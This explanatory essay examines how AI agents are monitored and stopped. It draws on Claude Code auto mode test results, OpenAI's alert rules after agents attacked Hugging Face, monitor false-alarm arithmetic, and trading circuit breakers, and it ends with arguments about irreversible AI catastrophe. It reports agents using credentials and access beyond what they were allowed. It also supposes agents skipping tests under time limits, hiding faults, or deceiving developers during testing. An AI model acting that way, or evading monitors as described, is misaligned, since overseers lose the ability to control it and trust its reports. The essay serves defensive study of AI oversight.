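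The reviewer did better when the danger was more obvious. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands Anthropic planted in its study of paid testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Apollo withheld some of the attacks, so Anthropic couldn't simply tune the reviewer to catch them.

An independent test had much worse results. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios built from four routine jobs, such as cleaning up old branches of code and restarting services. The scenarios deliberately put things the agent was allowed to change next to things it wasn't. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 overreaching actions, partly because it lets some kinds of action through unchecked, including edits to files inside the project. As a result, 93 of the 253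 actions never reached the reviewer. The reviewer also missed 70% of the overreaching actions that did reach it. The test used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so current versions may do better.

| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions from Anthropic's staff | 17% | 0.4% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Planted dangerous commands | 11% | Not measured |
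| Apollo's attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not measured |
| Deliberately ambiguous jobs | 81% | 19.8% |

The miss rate in ordinary use probably depends on how often users give vague instructions, and none of these tests measured that.

The agent's own judgement also affects how much a reviewer has to catch. Anthropic commissioned a test of attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the reviewer had almost nothing to catch. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's automated reviewer. This result is better evidence that a reviewer helps.

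Some errors happen because the reviewer can't see what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* describes a user who asks Claude Code to run a deployment tool. Auto mode allowed the command, which matched the user's request, and the tool overwrote a source file. An alternative system ran the command in a sandbox first and gave its reviewer a short report of the effects. Reading the report didn't slow the reviewer's decision. The reviewer saw that source code would be lost and blocked the command, and the agent then copied the files safely itself.

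When auto mode wrongly blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to do the task, so the error usually causes only one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands decisions back to the user. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, about 5,000 harmless actions would produce 20 wrong blocks. An afternoon of programming takes fewer actions than that, but an agent working for days could reach the limit without doing anything wrong.

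### OpenAI's rules after July 2026

Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's rules have allowed half an hour to raise an alert and another half hour to judge it, and they still leave the main decision to people. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show that the alarm is false.

Under this rule, staff have to stop the run when they can't tell what is happening. This makes sense because a mistaken pause wastes some computing time, but staff can resume the run afterwards.

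If no one answers a page, the agents could keep running. OpenAI is working on a system that would terminate a test automatically if the people it pages don't respond "within a short period of time". OpenAI doesn't specify the period or when the system will be ready.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have sent a page more than a day before the breach. If the breach began when the agents first obtained internal information, at 04:38 on July 11, the page would have come at least five hours before an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. A pause within an hour of the page might have prevented the whole attack. OpenAI also ran its automated reviewer over records of the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

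A test made with hindsight can show that the records contained a warning and that the monitor can recognise it. A monitor that failed such a test would be useless. But passing means little without the number of false alarms, because a monitor that paged staff about every run would pass too. The test also can't show whether the monitor would detect a different kind of attack.

In a stronger test, testers would fix the monitor's settings, run it on months of ordinary work and count how often it pages someone. Outsiders would then plant incidents that the monitor's designers had never seen, as Apollo did with auto mode.

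### A thousand false alarms

Even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones with a false alarm rate of 0.1%:

- true alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- false alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The monitor classifies 99.9% of actions correctly, but fewer than one in 100 of its alarms is real. Spending half an hour on each alarm would take staff about 500 hours, so they would probably start dismissing alarms without reading them, much as tired users approve requests.

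A monitor that caught all ten harmful actions would raise only one more true alarm. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 900 false alarms, so about one alarm in 12 would be real. At auto mode's rate of 0.4%, there would be about 4,000 false alarms. An agent can handle that many retries in a million actions, but no team could answer that many pages.

Harmful actions often come in groups, which makes them easier to catch. If all ten belong to one attack, the monitor has to catch only one to detect the attack. The company could also page staff only when the same run sets off several alarms, which would filter out many isolated false alarms. This would help with an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which took thousands of actions, but not with a single form on a police website.

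### When two layers fail together

A second monitor can catch harmful actions that the first one misses. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, the first misses 100. If the second misses 10% of those 100, then 10 get past both, or 1% of the total.

This calculation holds only if the failures are independent, meaning that the second monitor is no more likely to miss the actions the first missed than any others. If the second misses half of the 100 actions the first missed, 50 get through, or 5%, even though it still misses only 10% of all harmful actions. Two copies of the same model with the same instructions may miss nearly the same 100, so the second would add almost no protection.

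Companies can make failures more independent by giving each layer different information. In Claude Code, a separate program checks for hidden instructions in the web pages and files that the agent reads. The action reviewer never receives that material, so text that fools the agent can't directly fool the reviewer.

In July, many of OpenAI's sandboxes relied on the same package service, and agents that broke into it could bypass the network restrictions. OpenAI now recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security goal. A capable system may also evade or damage its monitor, which could defeat several controls at once.

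The effect of two layers also depends on whether one alarm is enough to block an action. If it is, fewer harmful actions get through, but the false alarms add up to nearly 2,000 in the example above. If both monitors must agree and their errors are independent, there would be only about one false alarm in a million actions, but 19% of harmful actions would get through. Auto mode requires both of its stages to agree. Its fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. Adding the slower stage cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

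### Safeguards that cause incidents

A safeguard must be able to interfere with other systems, so an error in it can disrupt them. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent an update to software that watches Windows computers for attacks. The update had 21 input fields where the software expected 20, which made the software read memory outside its proper range and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) records that the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. The update had affected about 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That is an average of about 109,000 machines a minute.

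CrowdStrike withdrew the update after little more than an hour, which protected machines that hadn't received it but didn't repair the ones that had crashed. Staff at first repaired those by hand, and CrowdStrike introduced automated repair on July 22. More than 97% of its Windows installations were back online by July 24, and about 99% by July 29, ten days after the update.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that a bug in the Content Validator, an automated safeguard that checks such updates before release, let the faulty one pass. The company trusted the validator, and similar updates had caused no trouble. CrowdStrike released full versions of its software in stages, starting with its own staff, but it didn't stage these smaller updates, which it designed for responding quickly to new threats. It has since begun to stage them too. This delays protection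 for some customers, but a faulty update should now reach far fewer machines before someone notices.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes two properties that make a system vulnerable. The parts of a complex system interact in ways its designers didn't foresee. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so a failure in one part quickly spreads to others. When a system has both properties, small failures can combine to defeat the safeguards before operators understand what is happening.

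In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow concluded that extra warnings and safeguards make a system more complex and can therefore create new kinds of accident. The book's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where four things failed, including a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled each failure separately. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators followed their training and made the situation worse.

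Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that safety devices can cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. But they think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one way of making systems safer, adding redundant protection. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling between its parts. Nor do engineers need to predict every accident, since lifeboats are useful whatever makes a ship sink.

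The CrowdStrike outage fits their view better than Perrow's. The system was tightly coupled, but the company could have loosened the coupling by releasing updates in stages, and better testing might have caught the extra field. By the same reasoning, taking away an agent's permission to delete records would be better than adding a third monitor.

AI agents that repair systems could bring back the complexity that such changes remove. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, responds to a proposal by the software engineer Boris Tane that AI agents should handle outages first and page a person only when they get stuck. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, but fears that an agent will one day fail to detect that it is stuck and make the fault worse by trying to repair it. People would then face a problem that was too hard for the agent and had been further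 complicated by its repairs. They might even have to counteract the agent while it kept making changes.

This is a prediction, and Hochstein doesn't cite an outage where it has happened. But it is plausible, because an agent can do this job only if it has permission to change live systems without approval. The people it pages would also be out of practice, which was Bainbridge's worry about automated plants. A company could reduce the risk by limiting how many repairs an agent may try before it pages someone, and by letting responders switch the agent off before they start work.

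### What to leave to automatic response

Whether to automate a response depends on how much harm a wrong stop does and how easily someone can undo it. In the example with nine true alarms and 1,000 false ones, suppose each true alarm lets the company prevent harm worth H, and each wrong stop causes a loss of C. Stopping automatically is worthwhile if 9H > 1,000C, which means H must be more than about 111 times C.

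Blocking a single command easily passes this test, since a wrong block wastes a few seconds, while a dangerous command could set work back by days. Shutting down a hospital's network could do as much harm as the attack it was meant to stop, so a shutdown would need a far more reliable alarm.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | How to undo it | Leave it to software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one action | A retry | Allow the action | Yes |
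| Slow or pause an agent | Lost time | Resume the task | Yes, and tell a person |
| Isolate an office computer | A few hours' work | Reconnect it | Yes, if false alarms are fairly rare |
| Roll back a live database | Recent genuine changes | Restore a copy of the newer state | Only after saving that copy |
| Change software on every machine | A widespread outage | Possibly one machine at a time | Only in stages, with automatic halts |
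| Shut down a hospital's network | Possible harm to patients | Restart it, though some harm may remain | No, a person should decide |

Automatic response therefore suits small stops that are easy to reverse, even when most alarms are false. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions.

An easily reversed stop can also give people time to make a decision that should be theirs. If software paused a run as soon as a severe alert came in, the half hour that OpenAI's staff have to judge the alert would no longer add to the total delay. A thousand false alarms would then pause tests for about 500 hours in total, which a company that runs many tests at once could probably tolerate.

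## Automatic trading halts as a test case

Financial exchanges have used short, reversible stops on fast machines for decades. On a modern exchange, most orders come from programs that read price changes, decide whether to buy or sell, and send an order within a small fraction of a second. The exchange's computer matches buy orders with sell orders, and unmatched orders wait in the order book. If the book holds few buy orders, one large sale can use them all up and push the price down a long way.

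People at a trading firm are on the loop, meaning they set limits, watch the totals and can switch a program off. Exchanges time-stamp every trade, so investigators can reconstruct a failure second by second, which is rarely possible with AI agents.

### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate US futures and stock markets, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints their summary.

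The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Prices had been falling all day because of the Greek debt crisis, and by 2:30 p.m. the buy orders waiting in the E-mini's order book had shrunk by 55% since the morning. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it finished in 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using both manual trading and programs that considered price and time.

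High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell constantly but hold little at any moment, bought many of the first contracts. At 2:41 they began to sell them. Their trading raised the volume, so the mutual fund's program sold faster, and the price fell 3% in four minutes. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price dropped another 1.7%. By then, less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained.

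At 2:45:28 the exchange automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then set a new starting price by auction. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, although the mutual fund's program was still running. The program sold its remaining contracts, about 40,000, by about 2:51, mostly while prices were rising.

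A five-second pause is too short for people to discuss what to do, but programs can send new orders in that time. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery. The timing supports this, but buyers might have returned at that price without the pause, and there is no way to test that.

The recovery in futures didn't immediately help individual stocks. At about 2:45 many trading firms' own systems paused automatically because prices had moved too far. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, how much the firm had lost, and whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few stocks, and many left the market. Customers' sell orders kept arriving, including automatic ones set off by the fall. With so few real buyers, some of these orders were filled at a penny, against placeholder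 bids that firms had entered only to satisfy a rule that they always quote a price.

Pausing made sense for each firm, and one firm's absence would hardly have mattered. But together the pauses removed buyers while sellers continued, whereas the futures exchange's halt had stopped both at once.

Most stocks were back at reasonable prices by about 3:00. That evening the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator cancelled every trade more than 60% away from the stock's 2:40 price, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities. Firms later told investigators that uncertainty about cancellations had made them less willing to trade. A firm that bought a stock cheaply and sold it again could have one of the two trades cancelled and be left with the other. The possibility of cancellation therefore discouraged some of the buying that would have limited the damage. CME Group reports that no trades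 in stock index futures were cancelled.

### The part played by fast traders

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) studied E-mini trading on May 6 and the three days before. It concluded that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse, because their programs took the last few contracts at the best price before slower traders could.

In the version published in 2017, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relation between these firms' trading and price changes was the same during the fall as on the previous days. The combined holdings of fast traders and slower market makers never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the 75,000 the mutual fund was selling. A monitor that checked each fast trader for a change in behaviour might have found nothing wrong, because the danger came from many programs behaving as usual in an unusual market.

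Researchers still disagree about the cause of the crash. A paper by the economist Albert Menkveld, quoted by the brokerage Themis Trading, found that the mutual fund's trades did not directly cause the steep price falls before the pause. The US government accused the trader Navinder Sarao of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading others with orders one intends to cancel. According to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin thought it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, and supported the regulators' account.

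The exchange's computer could trigger the five-second pause without anyone settling any of this, because it only had to detect that the next trades would move the price too far.

### Knight Capital

Exchange-wide pauses respond to prices, so they can fail to stop a firm that is losing money at fairly normal prices. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million this way on August 1, 2012, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The commonly quoted figure is $440 million.

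Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held an old function, unused since 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. The old function used to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter that the function relied on to stop and didn't test the function again.

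From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff didn't usually read them, so nobody acted before the market opened at 9:30. In the next 45 minutes the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with unwanted purchases of about $3.5 billion and unwanted sales of about $3.15 billion.

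As soon as the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up. But it was accumulating in an account that mixed shares from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair the system while it was still trading, and in one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. That switched on the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

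The account had a limit of $2 million. At that morning's average rate, Knight was adding about $2.5 million in unwanted positions every second, so it would have passed the limit almost immediately. Only a computer could have reacted in time, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The screen that staff were watching didn't display the limit either.

Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, already required brokers to have automatic controls that reject orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. Knight's staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that the controls complied, mainly by listing the existing ones and confirming that they worked. The staff hadn't asked what would happen if the order-sending system failed. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement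 action under the rule.

Either of two simple controls would probably have prevented most of the loss. One would have rejected orders once Knight passed its capital limit. The other would have stopped the server once Knight had traded more shares than its customers had ordered. A price limit would have been less useful. Of the 154 stocks involved, the SEC identified only 37 in which the price moved by more than 10% and Knight made more than half the trades.

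### Limits on single-stock prices

After the Flash Crash, regulators banned the placeholder quotes, as SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* recounts. They also introduced five-minute trading pauses for any stock in the scheme that moved 10% within five minutes. Limit Up/Limit Down, a more refined system, later replaced these pauses.

The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains how the price bands work. A computer averages the prices of each stock's trades over the previous five minutes to get a reference price, and sets a band around it. For most large companies, the band is 5% on either side. If the reference price is $25.00, nobody may trade the stock below $23.75 or above $26.25.

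If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, a 15-second countdown begins, during which trading can continue within the band. If buyers take the offer or the seller cancels it in that time, trading continues as before. If the offer is still there after 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes on every exchange.

In 2025 there were 97,195 of these countdowns and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses a day. Because 11% of the countdowns led to a pause, the 15-second test avoided most of the possible interruptions. The committee saw no need to change the bands, although countdowns had risen 29% in a year and pauses had risen 22%.

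The bands catch sudden moves but not steady ones, because the reference price follows the stock's price. A large company's shares could fall 1% every minute without leaving a 5% band, and after an hour they would have lost 45%. This is partly intentional, since the company may have become less valuable. But a circuit breaker for a harm that no one should tolerate at any speed also needs a limit on the total harm.

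The SEC approved a different design for overnight trading in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), with wider price bands between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. For most stocks, the lower limit is 20% below the official closing price or the last sale as of 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower. The limits stay fixed all night and block trades beyond them, but reaching one doesn't automatically pause the stock. Staff at the stock's listing exchange can halt it, and it then stays closed for the rest of the night.

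National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026) gives December 6, 2026 as the expected start of 23/5 trading. Overnight trading is still only about 0.9% of total share volume, according to Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026), and there are few buyers at those hours to absorb a large sale. The exchanges plan to use data from these sessions to propose permanent rules.

### When halts did badly

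On August 24, 2015, US share prices opened sharply lower after heavy selling in China. In the first 15 minutes, the shares of more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies fell at least 10% below their previous closing prices, according to the SEC. The price limits set off 1,278 halts that day.

Most of these halts affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. These funds accounted for about 85% of the halts, according to one estimate reported in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because traders buy the fund when it is cheaper than the shares and sell it when it is more expensive. To do this, they need to know what the shares are worth.

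InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that nearly half of the securities held by the funds didn't start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened that morning, because of safeguards against a catastrophic sell-off. Without current prices for those securities, the funds' prices fell rapidly, which triggered trading halts in the funds too. Delayed openings can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks 100 companies listed on Nasdaq, a different exchange, was also extremely volatile.

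China had a worse experience with its market-wide breaker, which took effect in January 2016 and lasted four trading days. A 5% fall in the main index halted all share trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On January 4, the breaker's first day in use, the index fell 5%, and soon after trading resumed the loss reached 7%. The same thing happened on January 7, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

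China's regulator said the breaker had produced a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell as a halt approaches. Shareholders who expect the market to fall 7% and trigger a halt may be unable to sell until the next day if they wait. Selling when the market is down 6% avoids that risk but pushes prices closer to the 7% limit, which gives other shareholders a stronger reason to sell.

The speed of the second falls in China fits this explanation. After the first halt, a further drop of only two percentage points would close the market. But investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a weakening currency and the coming end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Chinese shares fell about 5% again on January 11, when no breaker was in place to make traders rush to sell.

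Experience in the United States suggests that the magnet effect isn't inevitable. On four days in March 2020, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 halted the whole US stock market for 15 minutes. The index didn't fall as far as the next threshold, 13%, on any of those days. The single-stock figures for 2025 also count against a strong magnet effect, though they are weaker evidence because they cover what happens at the limit and not on the way to it. If traders at the edge of a band usually rushed to sell, offers would pile up there and more than 11% of countdowns would probably end in a pause.

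The magnet effect probably depends on how much a trader loses by being caught in a halt. A five-second halt in the futures market costs a trader almost nothing, while a day without being able to sell could ruin a trader who has borrowed money. China combined a long closure with a threshold that was easy to reach after the first halt.

An AI agent could have a similar incentive if it knew a limit was about to end its run. It might skip a test or send an unfinished payment before time ran out. A limit that saves the agent's work and lets it resume later would give it less reason to hurry.

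### Price, operator and cancellation

Halts worked best on May 6 in the futures market, where traders shared one price and one exchange. AI agents on open networks have no equivalent of that price. One agent may delete files while another leaks a password or sends a false police tip, and there is no common unit for adding up these harms. A company can put a circuit breaker on deletions or payments in its own systems, but on an open network the evidence is scattered, as it was when agents worked through other companies' systems before attacking Hugging Face.

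A number that is easy to measure may also be the wrong one to monitor. The mutual fund's program set its speed by trading volume, which was very high just as buyers were disappearing. Knight's failure suggests that, for some agents, a better measure is how much they have done compared with what someone asked for. If a user asks an agent to rename 200 files and it has changed 40,000, software can stop it without diagnosing the cause. This doesn't work for an open-ended task such as finding a flaw in a program, because nobody knows beforehand how many actions it should take.

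A company that runs agents on its own servers has a partial equivalent of a trading halt. It can stop all its agents if it can find them, though OpenAI needed ten days to find every running copy of its research models. It could also imitate the futures pause by letting agents keep reading and planning while blocking any action that changes another system. But no operator can stop every agent on the internet, because anyone with suitable hardware can run a model whose weights are public. Cloud companies and internet providers could stop some of these agents. US stock exchanges can coordinate their halts only because there are few of them, the regulator knows them all, and they are bound by the same rules.

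A partial halt could make matters worse, as it did for individual stocks in 2010. If responsible companies paused their agents during an attack, the attackers' agents would keep working, and defenders would lose the kind of help that Hugging Face used to read its logs. Agents could also run into a problem like the one funds had in August 2015. They increasingly rely on other agents and services for information, so stopping one may leave others acting on old data or none. Companies would need to test how stopping one part of a system affects the rest.

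Cancellation can work for other autonomous systems only where someone controls the records. Exchanges could cancel 20,000 trades because they knew both sides of each one. Trades also take time to settle, so shares and money often hadn't yet changed hands. The exchanges still cancelled only trades at extreme prices. Knight had to bear the loss on its own mistakes.

A bank may be able to reverse an agent's payment, but in most of an agent's dealings with strangers, no authority can order both sides to undo what they did. Companies can still copy the settlement delay by holding an agent's outgoing emails and payments for a few minutes before releasing them. A halt during that time would stop them before they took effect.

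## Harms that cannot be repaired

Exchanges could cancel the worst trades of the Flash Crash, but nobody can undo most of what an agent does on an open network. Stopping the agent prevents further harm but does not repair the harm it has already done.

### What people can undo

A harm is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state. When an agent deletes a file that the company has backed up, the company copies it back and loses a few minutes. A harm is compensable if nobody can restore the earlier state but money can make up for the loss. If an agent pays a swindler $5,000, an insurer can pay the owner the same amount, which leaves the owner about as well off as before. A harm is irreversible if neither remedy works. Death is irreversible, even though courts award money for it. A leaked secret is similar, because nobody can make the people who read it forget it.

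Stopping an agent quickly prevents only the harm it hasn't yet done. Suppose an agent emails a file of 10,000 patients' records to a stranger, and the hospital's software cuts the agent off two seconds later. Few responses are that fast, but the stranger already has all 10,000 records. If the agent had sent the records one at a time, at 50 a second, the same response would have protected 9,900 patients.

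Whether a harm can be repaired depends on preparation and timing as well as on the action itself. A deleted file is gone for good if there is no backup. Replacing a stolen password prevents harm only if the owner does it before the thief uses it. After the July attack, OpenAI and Hugging Face could cancel the credentials that agents had taken, but they couldn't undo what the agents had learned about source code.

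Who suffers the harm also matters. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether those people could recover. An endurable harm, such as a car theft for one person or a recession for a country, may be terrible, but its victims can recover or find ways to cope. A terminal harm, such as death for a person or genocide for a people, kills its victims or permanently cripples their prospects. Bostrom called a risk existential if it is terminal for humanity, meaning that it would end intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what that life could become.

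Societies can use incident response even for some irreversible harms, because the society survives and can make similar harms less likely. After a fatal air crash, investigators look for the cause and regulators change the rules. This makes later flights safer, although it doesn't help the passengers who died.

### The argument from irreversibility

The case against relying on incident response for catastrophes has three premises:

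1. Some failures of AI systems would be irreversible.
2. Such a failure could pass the harm threshold before any response takes effect.
3. No survivable version of the failure need come first.

If all three are true, people have to establish that a system is safe before they run it, because they may get no chance to respond or learn.

Bostrom called the reactive approach to existential risks, "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience", unworkable. That approach is close to incident response. He argued that people would have to foresee new threats and pay for prevention before anything had gone wrong. He expected them to do this badly because their habits and institutions grew out of disasters that humanity survived. He also thought markets might provide too little protection, since everyone benefits from a lower existential risk whether or not they pay for it.

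Terminal harms need a different standard from repairable ones. Suppose a failure has a 1% chance of happening each year. If repairing it costs $1 million, the average cost is $10,000 a year, which a company could pay indefinitely. If the failure is terminal, the chance of getting through a century without it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The only way to improve those odds is to make the failure less likely, because faster repairs don't help.

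Bostrom's point is almost true by definition, since nobody learns from a disaster that leaves no one alive, but it doesn't establish that AI could cause such a disaster. He did list a badly programmed superintelligence as a possible cause. In his example, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that researchers must get alignment (making an AI system pursue acceptable goals) right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong.

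Yudkowsky accepts that researchers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but worries that the lessons may not carry over. Researchers can't train a system by letting it do lethal things and correcting it afterwards, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope the result holds in dangerous ones. Some faults may not appear in safe conditions. For example, a system might behave well only because it can't yet deceive its developers. Yudkowsky doesn't think the problem is impossible in principle, and expects people could solve it with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

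He also gives an example in which people could not respond in time. An AI system emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, and persuades someone to mix the products. The mixture builds microscopic machines that spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bodies and kill everyone at once, so nobody is left to respond.

Readers have long argued about what counts as a critical try. In the discussion of *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky's 2026 restatement, one commenter defines it as a try that is likely to prevent further attempts. An approaching asteroid may not require a critical try if there is time to send a mission, see whether it worked and send another. In that case, there is only a deadline. But if the plan is to build a shield close to Earth, nobody can test it until the asteroid arrives.

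Another commenter describes this as a control problem, in which a system goes off course faster than its controllers can correct it. Engineers lost the Viking spacecraft as soon as they lost their only way of sending it corrections. Mars Observer failed after vapour had built up for 11 months. Its controllers had plenty of time to respond, but no sensor detected a problem.

### Failures that have nothing to do with speed

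Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, considers how trial and error can fail. In most fields, engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth argues that if this works for AI, people will probably survive anyway, so researchers who want to reduce extinction risk should concentrate on cases where it doesn't.

He briefly mentions two well-known cases. AI capabilities might jump suddenly, so the first system to make the jump would have to be right the first time. Or a system might behave well to deceive people, so testing it would reveal nothing. He spends most of the essay on more ordinary failures.

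People can train a system to hide its problems. Wentworth imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages. The programmers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's behaviour and developers train it towards higher ratings, has the same effect. In one experiment, a system that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold its hand in front of the ball so that it looked successful to a human observer.

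People may also fail to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines someone who asks an AI model for a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works and publishes the plans without asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol is a real case. It made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test would have had to run for decades at large scale to reveal the harm.

Finally, people may improve what they can measure and neglect what they actually want. A police force can learn by trial and error how to reduce reported crime, but if it does so by discouraging complaints, the streets are no safer. Wentworth takes this worry from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who feared that people could gradually lose control this way, with no moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

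Of these failures, only a sudden jump in capability is mainly a problem of speed. In the others, responders may have years but still not act because nobody has recognised the harm, so automating the response wouldn't help in a case like leaded petrol.

A critic in the comments on Wentworth's essay objects that trial and error can partly work. Training on human ratings fixes some problems and hides others, so it could still bring developers closer to a safe system. Wentworth replies that companies will fix the visible problems anyway, because customers complain about them, and that safety researchers add little by helping. This reply isn't evidence that the hidden problems are catastrophic, though it may be good advice about what to research. Wentworth puts the chance that trial and error fails to align advanced AI close to 100%, and the critic points out that Christiano, whose argument Wentworth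 relies on, is far less certain.

### Establishing safety beforehand

If people can't rely on correcting a catastrophe, they need some other way to know that a system is safe, but pure reasoning is a poor substitute for experience. *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) responds to Wentworth that small errors accumulate in any long chain of reasoning about the real world until the conclusion is worth very little. It is hard to think of a complex machine that engineers got right without testing any of its parts.

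Engineers sometimes succeed on the first full attempt. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) gives the example of the moon landing, where engineers first worked in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones to make them reasonably confident. Whether researchers can do the same for AI depends on how closely a safe test can resemble the dangerous case, and people who worry about first critical tries doubt that the resemblance can be close enough.

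Knowing about a danger in advance isn't enough either. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, at least two people had worked out, in classified reports, how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode under the conditions in which one later did. The authorities considered the technical fix too expensive and told operators to avoid those conditions. But the control room didn't display the number operators needed to follow this instruction, so they had to get it from a computer in another building.

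### The steps between a digital failure and a physical one

Small irreversible harms are common, so the dispute is about large ones. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject the idea that an AI agent outside human control is a catastrophe in itself. They think people who believe this assume the agent could do harm in endless ways. They would identify particular risks and defend against each one with measures outside the AI system. They consider cyberattacks urgent because agents can carry them out without human help, and they also want defences against biological weapons and military AI. Such defences also work against criminals, who can misuse even a model that does exactly what its user wants.

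Software can act within milliseconds, but a catastrophe usually requires events outside the computer, which take longer.

Biology is the clearest case. To start an epidemic, someone has to obtain the genetic material, grow the organism and release it, and the disease then takes time to spread. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against known pathogens and refuse any that match. Even in Yudkowsky's example, the AI system needs a supplier to ship the proteins and a person to mix them, and either could refuse.

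An AI system that escapes its developers also faces economic obstacles, because it still needs chips, electricity and repairs, and has to buy them, steal them or persuade someone to supply them. Gruetzemacher says an AI system would need data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies to operate worldwide, and proposes aiming containment at them. Kapoor and Narayanan note that criminals usually find it harder to make money from a break-in than to break in.

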